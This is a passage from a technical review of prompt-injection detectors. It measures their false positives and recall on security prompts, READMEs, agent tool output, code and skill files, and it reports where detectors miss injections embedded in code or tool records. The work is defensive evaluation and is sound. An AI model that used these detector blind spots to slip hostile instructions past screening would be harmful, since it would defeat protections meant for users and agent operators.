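A high FPR on NotInject is strong evidence of a fault, because the sentences are plainly harmless. A low FPR is much weaker evidence that a detector is safe to use, partly because the test is small. Suppose a detector's true FPR on sentences of this kind is $p$, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no errors on $n$ sentences is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit on $p$ after a clean result:

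$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 339 sentences the limit is about 0.9%, so LLaDA-Guard's true rate could be that high despite its perfect score. For the 113 three-word sentences alone, the limit is 2.6%. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.9% of segments would flag a benign README of ten segments about 9% of the time, if errors are independent. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 sentences without an error. The formula also somewhat understates the limit here, because all 339 sentences draw on the same 113 words and come from the same language model, so errors are likely to cluster.

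Adding more sentences of the same kind to NotInject would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but it wouldn't show how a detector handles other text. Every item in NotInject contains a trigger word, so it probably overstates the error rate on ordinary chat. It probably understates the rate on security writing, because Li and Liu removed anything that contained an injection, even a quoted one, which rules out vulnerability reports that reproduce an attack. Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may underestimate over-defense in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

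A detector may also do well because its training data resembles the test. Mozilla.ai marks PIGuard's NotInject result as contaminated. Its guide *Benchmarks & Model Cards* illustrates this flag with a detector trained on the dataset used to test it. Li and Liu did not train PIGuard on NotInject itself, but they trained it on benign sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote around one, two or three suspicious tokens, using the same prompt as for NotInject. They also chose how many of these sentences to generate by comparing average scores that included NotInject. PIGuard's false positive rate would therefore probably be higher than 13% on trigger words in less familiar sentences.

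A detector that scores well on one test may do much worse on another. Kholkar and Ahuja trained their detector, CaptureGuard, on prompts generated in the same way as their test, and it flagged no more than about 2% of the benign test prompts. It flagged 21% on NotInject, the source of the test's trigger words.

Liu found a similar effect for attacks. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. PIGuard caught 95% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false positive rate, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. It had also seen many attacks from a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed that collection's attacks in tool outputs, where the surrounding text was unfamiliar, PIGuard did no better on the attacks it had seen. It caught 52% of the outputs containing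 them and 56% of those containing unseen attacks.

Scores on trigger-word tests may become less informative as more developers train on hard negatives, which are benign examples chosen because they resemble attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) follows up on NotInject's findings and tests this kind of training for email assistants. Shire and Kim found that the training nearly eliminated false positives on their curated examples but left most of the false positives on security text from outside sources.

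## False positives on security writing

That security text comes from PIDS-Bench, a benchmark that Shire and Kim published in September 2026. They trained three detectors of their own on its large corpus of attacks and ordinary prompts. The benchmark also has several smaller sets that each test one kind of difficulty, and one of these contains only benign text about security and the behaviour of language models.

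### The training corpus

The corpus consists of 18,363 injections and 16,637 benign texts. About half of the injections come from three public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini produced the other half by paraphrasing attacks. Most of the benign texts began as requests in public collections for training chatbots, such as Stanford's Alpaca, and GPT-4o-mini reworded all of them. Shire and Kim used 27,093 texts for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 as an ordinary test set. They kept all versions of a text in the same part, so the test set contains no reworded copies of training examples.

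The simplest of their three detectors is the word-frequency model that did badly on legal prose. The other two are encoders, a DeBERTa model and the smaller DistilBERT. Shire and Kim trained each encoder five times from different random starting points, and the figures below are averages unless they refer to a single run.

### The 1,472 benign texts

Shire and Kim took 872 of the security texts from public collections of chatbot prompts: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. They filtered for prompts that mentioned security, system prompts, prompt design or related topics. The filter selected by subject alone, so the sample isn't biased towards texts that a particular detector gets wrong.

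The other 600 texts were written for the test, 75 in each of eight families: security education, red-team framing, attack analysis, guardrail design, policy discussion, harmless commands, fiction and role-play, and technical documentation. They refer to system prompts or use instruction-like phrasing but aren't attempts to manipulate a model. None of the 1,472 texts appears in the training data.

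The labels matter because a real attack in this set would count as a false positive whenever a detector caught it. In the 200-text audit, the two annotators disagreed only once about whether a text was benign, but Shire judged three texts not clearly benign. Shire and Kim estimate a label error rate of 0.5% from the single disagreement. Counting the three doubtful texts as errors would give 1.5%, and with sampling error the true rate could be as high as 4%. Even 4% would explain only a small part of the false-positive rates below. But both annotators worked on the project, and nobody outside it has audited the labels.

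The annotators found it harder to agree on which texts were about security. Shire counted 129 of the 200 as security texts. The second annotator used a narrower standard, and the two agreed on about three quarters of the sample. A third or more of the set may therefore be about instructions and language models in general.

### How often detectors flag them

The DeBERTa detector has an F1 score of 0.988 and an FPR of 1.2% on the ordinary test set, but it flags 31% of the public security texts and 48% of the written ones. The table shows all seven detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published F1 scores and the composition of the test set.

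| Detector | Recall, ordinary test set | FPR, ordinary test set | FPR, all security texts | FPR, public texts | FPR, written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the corpus | about 99% | 1.2% | 38.3% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained on the corpus | about 99% | 2.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-frequency model | about 98% | 5.1% | 40.9% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 86% | about 5% | 21.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
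| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | about 45% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 37% | about 0% | 15.2% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 42% | about 6% | 18.0% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa-PI is the deepset detector that flagged 95% of NotInject, so its result here is unsurprising. The rise for the DeBERTa detector is far too large to be due to chance. Resampling the public texts gives a 95% interval of 29% to 34%, and the standard deviation between training runs is about five percentage points.

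Prompt Guard 2 has the lowest overall FPR on security text, but it also misses 63% of the injections in the ordinary test set. Dividing a detector's flag rate on attacks by its flag rate on benign security text takes both into account. ProtectAI has the best ratio in the table, at 4.0. The ratio is 2.6 for the DeBERTa detector, about 2.4 for Prompt Guard 2 and only 1.2 for DeBERTa-PI. These ratios depend on the threshold, so they describe the detectors at their default settings and may not show which one ranks texts best.

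Shire and Kim suggest that specialised training on injections causes over-defense, because the detectors they trained flag more security text than Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, the two models they classify as general. This evidence is weak because those two models also catch less than half of the attacks. ProtectAI's specialised detector is a counterexample on the public texts, where it flags 8% and Llama Guard flags 24%.

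ProtectAI's FPR is also much higher on the written texts than on the public ones. A developer who looked only at the public texts might consider the rate tolerable, but would probably reject the detector based on the written texts alone. Shire and Kim don't report results for each of the eight families, so the rate for technical documentation alone is unknown.

### From a stress test to real traffic

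Shire and Kim describe these rates as stress-test results and warn against reading them as estimates for live traffic. An application's overall FPR depends on how much of its benign traffic is about security. If a fraction $s$ resembles the public security texts and the rest resembles the ordinary test set, the DeBERTa detector's overall rate is

$$\text{FPR} = 0.012(1-s) + 0.314s.$$

If security writing made up 1% of the input, the overall false positive rate would be 1.5%, barely higher than on the ordinary test set. The rate would be 16% if it made up half the input, as it might for a chatbot that teaches security.

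The PIDS-Bench texts are also prompts, not articles or reports. The closest evidence on longer writing is Corll's test on whitepapers, CTF writeups and red-team documents. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model had an FPR of 21% in that test, not far from the larger model's 15% on PIDS-Bench. Corll's own detector had an FPR of 52%, which fell to 12% at a much higher threshold. Corll calls the 2,386 documents an adversarial challenge set, so these rates are not estimates for typical security documents either.

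Some of the increase from 1.2% to 31% could be due to writing style. GPT-4o-mini reworded the benign texts in the training corpus and the ordinary test set, but the LMSYS prompts keep their original wording. The DeBERTa detector might have learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's smooth prose as a sign of benign text, in which case it would flag some untidy prompts on any subject. Shire and Kim could test this by running the detector on LMSYS prompts unrelated to security, but they report no such result.

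In tests on other outside collections, DistilBERT flagged 0.2% of benign medical texts, 1.0% of financial texts and 25% of legal texts. The low medical and financial rates suggest that unfamiliar writing is not enough by itself to cause many false positives, but the legal rate indicates that an unfamiliar subject or format can matter even without security vocabulary.

### Suspicious words

The keyword rules give the simplest evidence that vocabulary contributes to these errors. They raised no false alarms on the ordinary test set, but they flagged 337 of the 1,472 benign security texts (22.9%), compared with 3.5% of ordinary injections.

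The word-frequency model learns from examples, but its reasoning is easy to inspect. It uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, and calculates the log-odds that a text is an injection as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $x_j$ measures how prominent word or pair $j$ is in the text, and $w_j$ is the weight that the model learned for it. The largest positive weights belong to common words such as "and" and "the", which reveal little about attacks. The next group contains words related to security and instructions, including "tool" (5.88), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11), "guidelines" (5.03) and "hidden" (4.06).

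If "disregard" has a prominence of 0.2 in a short prompt, it adds 5.18 × 0.2, or about 1.04, to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of an injection by 2.8. The word adds the same amount whether the writer is giving an order or quoting one. Only other words and pairs in the text can offset this increase, and the model has no general way to represent quotation.

Of the 872 public texts, 198 contain terms associated with overriding instructions, and 342 contain references to systems, tools or context. Shire and Kim give two examples of benign questions that the model flagged. One asks why a phrase telling a model to disregard its system prompt is risky in a legal research tool, and it scored 0.717. The other asks for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks, and it scored 0.850, although it quotes no attack. Both questions mention "a legal research tool", so they may well come from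 a template rather than a real user's conversation.

The weights explain only the word-frequency model. Shire and Kim suspect that the encoders rely on similar associations but did not test this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, provide more direct evidence about released detectors. They took the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words, removed those words, and compared the false-positive rates.

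| Detector | FPR with trigger words | FPR without trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words seem to account for most of Prompt Guard 2's errors and more than half of ProtectAI's. They account for almost none of deepset's, since that detector flags nearly everything with or without them. Deleting the words gives better evidence than the attention plot for NotInject because it shows how the detectors behave without them. But deletion can also change a sentence's length and grammar, and the test sentences are not security writing, where words such as "disregard" tend to appear with other signs of an attack.

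### Instructions and formatting

Shire and Kim next asked whether sentence structure matters as well as vocabulary. They tagged public texts containing a complete construction that gives the model a persona, asks it to imagine a situation, or tells it to run or call something. A single suspicious word wasn't enough. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59.1% of the tagged texts and 24.7% of the rest, while DistilBERT flagged 69.9% of the tagged texts and 41.3% of the rest.

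The gap also appears within a single collection. Among LMSYS prompts that don't discuss AI, the DeBERTa detector flagged 62.7% of the tagged texts and 38.3% of the others. This suggests that the result isn't only due to one of the three collections having both more instructions and more false positives.

Instructions do not explain most of the DeBERTa detector's false positives, though. Over half come from untagged texts, which have a lower false positive rate but are much more numerous. The published rates imply that only about a fifth of the public texts have the tag.

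A text's source collection has a smaller, separate effect. The DeBERTa detector flagged 37.0% of the texts from LMSYS, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. Shire and Kim measured each factor's correlation with false positives while holding the other constant, and found 0.25 for structure and 0.17 for source. Squaring these correlations shows that structure explains about 6% of the variation that source leaves unexplained, and source explains about 3% of the variation that structure leaves unexplained. Most of the variation in which texts are flagged therefore comes from other factors.

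Familiarity could explain the effect of source, because the training data also included reworded benign texts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS. The collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show whether familiarity is the cause.

Formatting can make false positives much more common. Shire and Kim made three altered versions of each of 333 benign security texts. The DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of the texts when they appeared as a value in JSON, a format that tools often use to return data. It flagged 80% when other text surrounded them and 92% when they followed an opening that resembled a system prompt. ProtectAI's detector flagged 45% of the altered texts overall, and DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them.

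The result for surrounding text is surprising, since extra context should help a detector recognise a mention of an attack. The result for the system-prompt opening is harder to interpret because the opening may change a text's purpose, and nobody independently checked the labels after the alterations. All 333 original texts were about security or related topics, so these rates don't apply to ordinary JSON.

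### Learning the dataset

Researchers can directly test whether a detector depends on familiar sources by training it without one source and then testing it on that source. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, an ICLR workshop paper, with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts. Fomin tested probes, not text encoders.

Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign texts. A probe can classify texts from these datasets correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, even if it has learned nothing about injections. Such a probe also scores well on test data from the usual random split, because the training and test data both contain texts from every dataset.

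For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 with the usual split to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. The probe therefore ranked a benign text above an attack in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. For three other language models, AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar problem with an encoder. Its detector was 100% accurate on a random split but only 75.5% accurate when the test set consisted mainly of attack types absent from training. In the random split, 70% of the test texts shared their first 50 characters with a training text.

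Fomin then looked for the shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A linear classifier assigned a weight $w_j$ to each feature, and Fomin recalculated the weight after leaving out each dataset $i$. The feature's retention is the lowest fraction of the original weight that remained:

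$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, meaning its weight fell by more than half, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was missing. For the Llama model, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts. For Gemma 3 27B, the figure was 44%. The percentage depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

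These shortcuts may not be why the probes fail on new datasets. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the failures. A separate classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, so many features did contain information about the source.

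A detector trained on the PIDS-Bench corpus could also partly learn to separate attack datasets from chatbot datasets, because the corpus's injections and benign texts come from different collections. It would then do very well on the ordinary test set but have no sound basis for judging a security question from LMSYS. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly, because Shire and Kim haven't retrained their detectors with one source left out.

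In Fomin's tests, the probe flagged 0.8% of benign emails from the Enron collection when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. It flagged only 0.4% of Dolly prompts when Dolly was missing from training, probably because the training data still included similar chatbot prompts. Enron had no comparable substitute, since one of the other email datasets contained only attacks and another dataset that included emails was 95% attacks. Without Enron, the probe may have learned that an email is likely to be an injection.

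## False positives on READMEs and tool output

Besides emails, agents open other kinds of text that detectors seldom train on. In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen released detectors on README files, emails, web pages and tool output. The detectors ranged from encoders released in 2023 to 2026 models built to screen what agents read. Liu prepared the inputs as each model card describes and measured false positives at the default threshold of 0.5.

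Liu sampled 7,504 chunks of ordinary text, each 80 to 220 words long, with about 2,500 each from GitHub READMEs, business emails and educational web pages. Liu treated every chunk as benign, which is reasonable for the READMEs because the GitHub census found hidden attacks in only four of two million repositories.

### README files

PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README chunks, but its overall rate of 9.4% implies that it flagged only about 2% of emails and web pages combined. ProtectAI's second version flagged 9.8% of the README chunks, but only 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages. Liu excluded the deepset and fmops detectors because they flagged every chunk.

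The chunks that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, links and badges (small images that show, for example, whether a project's latest build succeeded). When Liu stripped the markup, PIGuard's false positive rate fell to 5.6% and ProtectAI's to 4.2%. Markup seems to cause about three quarters of PIGuard's false positives on READMEs and more than half of ProtectAI's. The rates without markup are well above those for emails and web pages, so something else about READMEs must also cause false positives.

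Every README chunk in this test was benign, so the experiment doesn't measure how stripping affects recall. A developer who strips markup before detection should give the agent the same stripped text. Otherwise the agent will receive material the detector never scored, such as the HTML comments that the GitHub census searched.

Liu doesn't give separate README rates for most detectors, but the overall rates limit how high they could be. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.1% of all chunks, or about eight. Even if all eight came from READMEs, its README rate would be about 0.3%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 1% for the smaller model.

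Installation steps and commands could explain some of the errors that remain in text without markup. This is consistent with *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, which reports that its layered defence's errors mostly involved instruction-like text but gives no count. The defence's content filter alone flagged 8.2% of 500 benign retrieved passages, and adding the other layers reduced the rate to 5.7%. The filter searches for words such as "override", so these errors may be partly due to its design.

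### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Tool output is harder to sample than READMEs because it depends on what the agent does. Liu avoided this problem by using two benchmarks that supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu replayed the calls without a language model, in simulated environments containing no attacks, and recorded what the tools returned. The outputs are benign by construction, so nobody had to judge them individually.

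AgentDojo provided 339 outputs from 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. Its tools return YAML, a text format that lists keys and their values. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, provided 1,533 JSON outputs from 675 tasks.

The table includes Sheltron, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs' detector, which their makers designed for text that agents read. Prismor is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that its developers fine-tuned on ordinary injection prompts. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one of the task's outputs.

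| Detector | FPR, ordinary text | FPR, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Tasks blocked, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
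| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Liu reports that the flagged outputs contained no instructions. A typical one is the password confirmation `{'message': 'Password updated.'}`, which PIGuard scored 1.00. It doesn't quote an attack either. The word "password" may have raised the score, since attackers often ask for credentials, but Liu didn't test this. The detectors built for agent inputs did not flag the message.

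### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

One false alarm is enough to block a task. If errors are independent, the share of blocked tasks is $1-(1-f)^n$, as in the earlier calculation, where $f$ is the FPR and $n$ is the number of outputs per task. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average, so ProtectAI's FPR of 30.1% would block 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu found.

Errors cluster in the same tasks more for some detectors than for others. Prompt Guard 1 wrongly flagged 108 AgentDojo outputs and blocked 52 tasks, while the second version of ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged 102 outputs but blocked 67 tasks. The first version of ProtectAI's detector raised 12 false alarms, each of which blocked a different task.

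Longer tasks require a much lower FPR. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and errors are independent, the FPR must be about 0.05% to keep the chance of any false alarm below 10%. By the rule of three, a test would need about 6,000 benign outputs without an error to support that rate, more than three times as many as Liu tested. The zeros in the table are encouraging, but they don't show that a detector is suitable for long coding sessions.

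### What happens in live agents

Replaying tool calls shows which tasks contain a false alarm, but not whether a live agent would recover from it. The original benchmark paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), tested a ProtectAI classifier that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool output. The paper concluded that the detector had too many false positives and significantly reduced the number of tasks completed.

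Two later studies report figures for agents that were not under attack. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested the second version of ProtectAI's detector with three language models. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with AgentDojo's detector, and apparently used the same detector on τ-bench.

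| Study | Benchmark | Agent's language model | Tasks completed without detector | Tasks completed with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo | gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 39.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 34.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo | Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 37.1% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 41.5% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | τ-bench | GPT-4o | 51.7% | 6.9% |

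With the detector, the AgentDojo agents completed 44% to 69% as many tasks as they did without it. Liu's blocked-task rate for ProtectAI's second version would imply about 31%, so the replay probably overstates the damage on this benchmark. One possible reason is that some false alarms come too late to matter. If a detector blocks the confirmation of a password change, the password has already changed and the task may be complete. However, the agent doesn't see the confirmation and might repeat the action, which is harmless for a password change but would send a payment twice.

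With the detector, the τ-bench agent completed only 13% as many tasks as without it, slightly below the 20% estimated from the replay. The detector also stopped every attack there, but that is less impressive because the agent could complete so few tasks.

*WARD* (2026) compares false alarms with lost performance for agents that browse websites. On 802 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the larger WebAgentGuard model had an FPR of 13.1% and reduced a GPT-4o agent's performance by 7.9%. The smaller of WARD's own two guard models had an FPR of 0.26% and reduced performance by 0.37%. Performance can fall by less than the FPR because a false alarm makes no difference on a task that the agent would have failed anyway. WebAgentGuard's FPR was 18.5% on GitLab, a site for hosting code, and 4.6% on Wikipedia.

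### The same content in another format

The README experiment suggests that detectors react to formatting, and Liu tested this on tool output too. Removing YAML keys, such as `sender` and `subject` in an email, from AgentDojo outputs lowered PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall at the default threshold (73.1% before and 74.3% after). The 20.0% rate is lower than the 29.5% in the table because this experiment used a smaller set of benign outputs.

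Another option is to give the detector the text's source. Sheltron's input begins with tokens for the text's role, trust level and source type. The application supplies these labels, so an attacker who controls only the text can't choose them. When Liu labelled tool output as a tool result instead of the generic "other", the share of AgentDojo outputs that Sheltron flagged fell from 28.6% to 10.6%, and its FPR on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

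Giving a detector more context doesn't always reduce false positives. Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, in a field that its encoder accepts but that has no usage instructions in its model card. Sheltron's FPR rose to 26.0% on AgentDojo and 69.7% on τ-bench, perhaps because it had not been trained on inputs of this kind.

Removing markup lowers the false positive rate (FPR) of some detectors and raises that of others. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave detectors 9,175 benign web pages in three text formats: the original HTML, Markdown, and an accessibility tree (the structured description of a page that screen readers use). GPT-5.4 nano, a small general-purpose model prompted to find injections, had an FPR of 48% on HTML and 29% on Markdown. Mistral NeMo's FPR was 45% on HTML, 52% on Markdown and 63% on accessibility trees. The detector that Chen and colleagues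 trained on all three formats had an FPR of 1.4% on HTML and 7.4% on Markdown.

Chen and colleagues built most of these pages from pages on which they had found injections, so the set is not a random sample of the web. Comparing the formats is still informative because each detector received the same pages in all three. Developers should therefore measure false positives in the exact format their detector will receive.

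### What carries over to another benchmark

A detector's false positive rate on ordinary text is a poor predictor of its rate on tool output. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but less than 1% of tool output on both benchmarks, while the second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged tool output more often than ordinary text.

To compare rankings, Liu used Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of detectors and checks whether the two benchmarks rank them in the same order. If $C$ pairs have the same order and $D$ have opposite orders, then without ties

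$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. For false-positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench, tau was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. The same calculation for ordinary text and AgentDojo, using Liu's published rates, gives about 0.34. With fifteen detectors, a value that low could be due to chance.

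The two agent benchmarks have different authors, subjects and formats, but the tools in both return structured records and short confirmations. Detectors whose benign training examples were chat prompts may have been trained on little text like this, which would explain why the detector rankings on the two benchmarks are similar. Training on agent data doesn't seem necessary to avoid these false positives, since Prompt Guard 2's model cards mention no such training and both versions rarely flagged benign tool output.

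The detectors' false positive rates are less consistent across benchmarks than their rankings. Prismor flagged 6.5% of AgentDojo outputs and 46.2% of τ-bench outputs, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% and 4.8%, respectively. One agent benchmark can help a team rule out bad detectors, but the team still needs to test the rest on its own tools.

### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

A low FPR is useful only if the detector also catches injections. Liu inserted attacks into AgentDojo's records and τ-bench's product names, replayed the tool calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu then set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 1%.

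| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The rankings for recall agree much less than those for false positives, with a tau of 0.28. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swap ranks. The two language-model judges in the study caught between 54% and 78% of the injections, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did.

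PIGuard's AUROC on AgentDojo is 0.83, so it usually scores an injection above a benign output. But its recall is only 2.1%, because some benign outputs, such as the password confirmation, score near the maximum, and a threshold high enough to pass most of them also passes nearly every injection. At the default threshold, PIGuard catches 73% of the injections but flags 20% of the benign outputs.

The format changes help less at this stricter setting. Removing YAML keys raised recall from 2.1% to 3.0% for PIGuard and from 0.5% to 13.2% for ProtectAI's second version. Labelling the source as a tool result lowered Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% but raised it on τ-bench from 92.3% to 95.2%.

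The AgentDojo recall figures may be too high because the set of benign outputs is small and unusually easy. It contains only the outputs that the attacks left unchanged. According to the published counts, these are 195 of the original 339, each repeated for three types of attack, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to about two distinct outputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 39 of these 195 but 100 of the full 339. It must therefore have flagged 61 of the other 144 (42%) when they were clean. Detectors are most needed on those 144, because an outsider could place text in them. They include emails and calendar entries. A threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on the easier outputs would probably flag more than 1% of all clean tool output.

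## Source code, test fixtures and agent instruction files

On source code, missed attacks may be a bigger problem for detectors than false alarms. Shire and Kim tested detectors on 250 benign functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of open-source code, and on 250 injections that GPT-4o-mini had phrased in programming terms. They did the same for law, with benign texts from the European Court of Human Rights. The threshold was 0.5.

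| Detector | FPR, code | Recall, code | FPR, legal | Recall, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 2.9% | 43.5% | 25.4% | 99.2% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.4% | 91.6% | 25.2% | 96.8% |

DistilBERT's false-positive rate on code is close to its 2.5% on ordinary prompts, but it misses more than half of the injections in code, compared with about 1% on the ordinary test set. A developer who measured only false positives would overlook these misses. Unfamiliar text can evidently push scores in either direction, since many injections in code scored below the threshold and many benign legal texts scored above it.

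DistilBERT's results vary widely across its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for recall on code and 20 for the false-positive rate on legal texts. Another run could easily flag 5% or 45% of legal texts. The word-frequency model gives the same result every time, so its 25.2% false-positive rate on legal texts is better evidence that legal prose causes false positives. Its 0.4% rate on code comes from one flagged function out of 250, and the true rate could be as high as 2%.

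### Natural language inside code

A low FPR on functions is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on other text in a repository. Comments and error messages are ordinary prose, applications built on language models often keep their prompts in source files, and security tools come with test fixtures (sample inputs for automated tests) that may contain complete attacks. Stored prompts may be especially prone to false positives, given Protect AI's warning about system prompts.

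Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, looked at strings inside compiled programs. They studied agents that work out what a program does using a decompiler, which turns an executable file back into approximate source code. One tool gives the agent the program's printable strings and another gives it the decompiled functions. Crawford and McClure compiled 100 benign C programs and 40 with embedded injections, which produced 275 benign texts and 89 malicious ones.

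The paper compares two detectors on a held-out test set. The first flags any text between angle brackets, because the attacks imitated the bracketed markers that separate turns in a model's conversation. It had no false positives but caught only 60% of the malicious texts. The second, a small neural network on top of a language model, had a recall of 100%, a precision of 83.3% and an accuracy of 97.6%. These figures are consistent with a test set of five malicious texts and 36 benign ones, one of which it flagged, which would make its false positive rate 2.8%. The paper's 15% split implies a test set of 55 texts rather than 41. With only 36 benign texts, the bracket rule could have a true false positive rate of 8% and still flag none of them.

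The benign programs were also easy, since most came from collections for beginners. The bracket rule works because decompiled C rarely contains text in angle brackets. The rule would flag almost any HTML file and most C source files, because the opening lines of C source files usually name libraries in angle brackets.

### Scanners of agent skills

An agent skill is a package of Markdown instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. Nearly all of it consists of instructions that the user normally wants the agent to follow. Scanners that check skills before installation look for credential theft and backdoors as well as injections, so their error rates aren't directly comparable to those of injection detectors. But both have difficulty telling legitimate instructions from hostile ones.

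Several papers compared scanners on benign and malicious skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 60 benign skills and 80 malicious ones. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 benign files and 150 malicious ones, and *AgentTrap* (2026) used 50 benign cases and 91 malicious ones. *SkillSentry* (2026) and *Scan Before You Install* (2026) both used SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 cases. Its makers distilled these from 62,652 skills on public marketplaces, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026).

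| Scanner | Tested in | Benign skills flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARA pattern rules | Truong-Le and colleagues | 82% | 91% |
| Cisco, with a language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 67% | 85% |
| Cisco, without one | Truong-Le and colleagues | 55% | 91% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | Truong-Le and colleagues | 28% | 33% |
| Cisco, with a language model | *SkillSentry* | 54% | 97% |
| Text patterns | *AgentTrap* | 14% | 34% |
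| Language-model judge | *AgentTrap* | 4% | 88% |
| The paper's own scanner | *Scan Before You Install* | 7.1% | 95% |
| SkillGate | Yang and colleagues | 1.1% | 77% |

The three lowest rates come from papers that present the scanners being tested, so they may be too low. Two older tools did much worse than SkillGate on the same 1,500 benign files. ClawVet flagged 756 of them and SkillScanner flagged 261.

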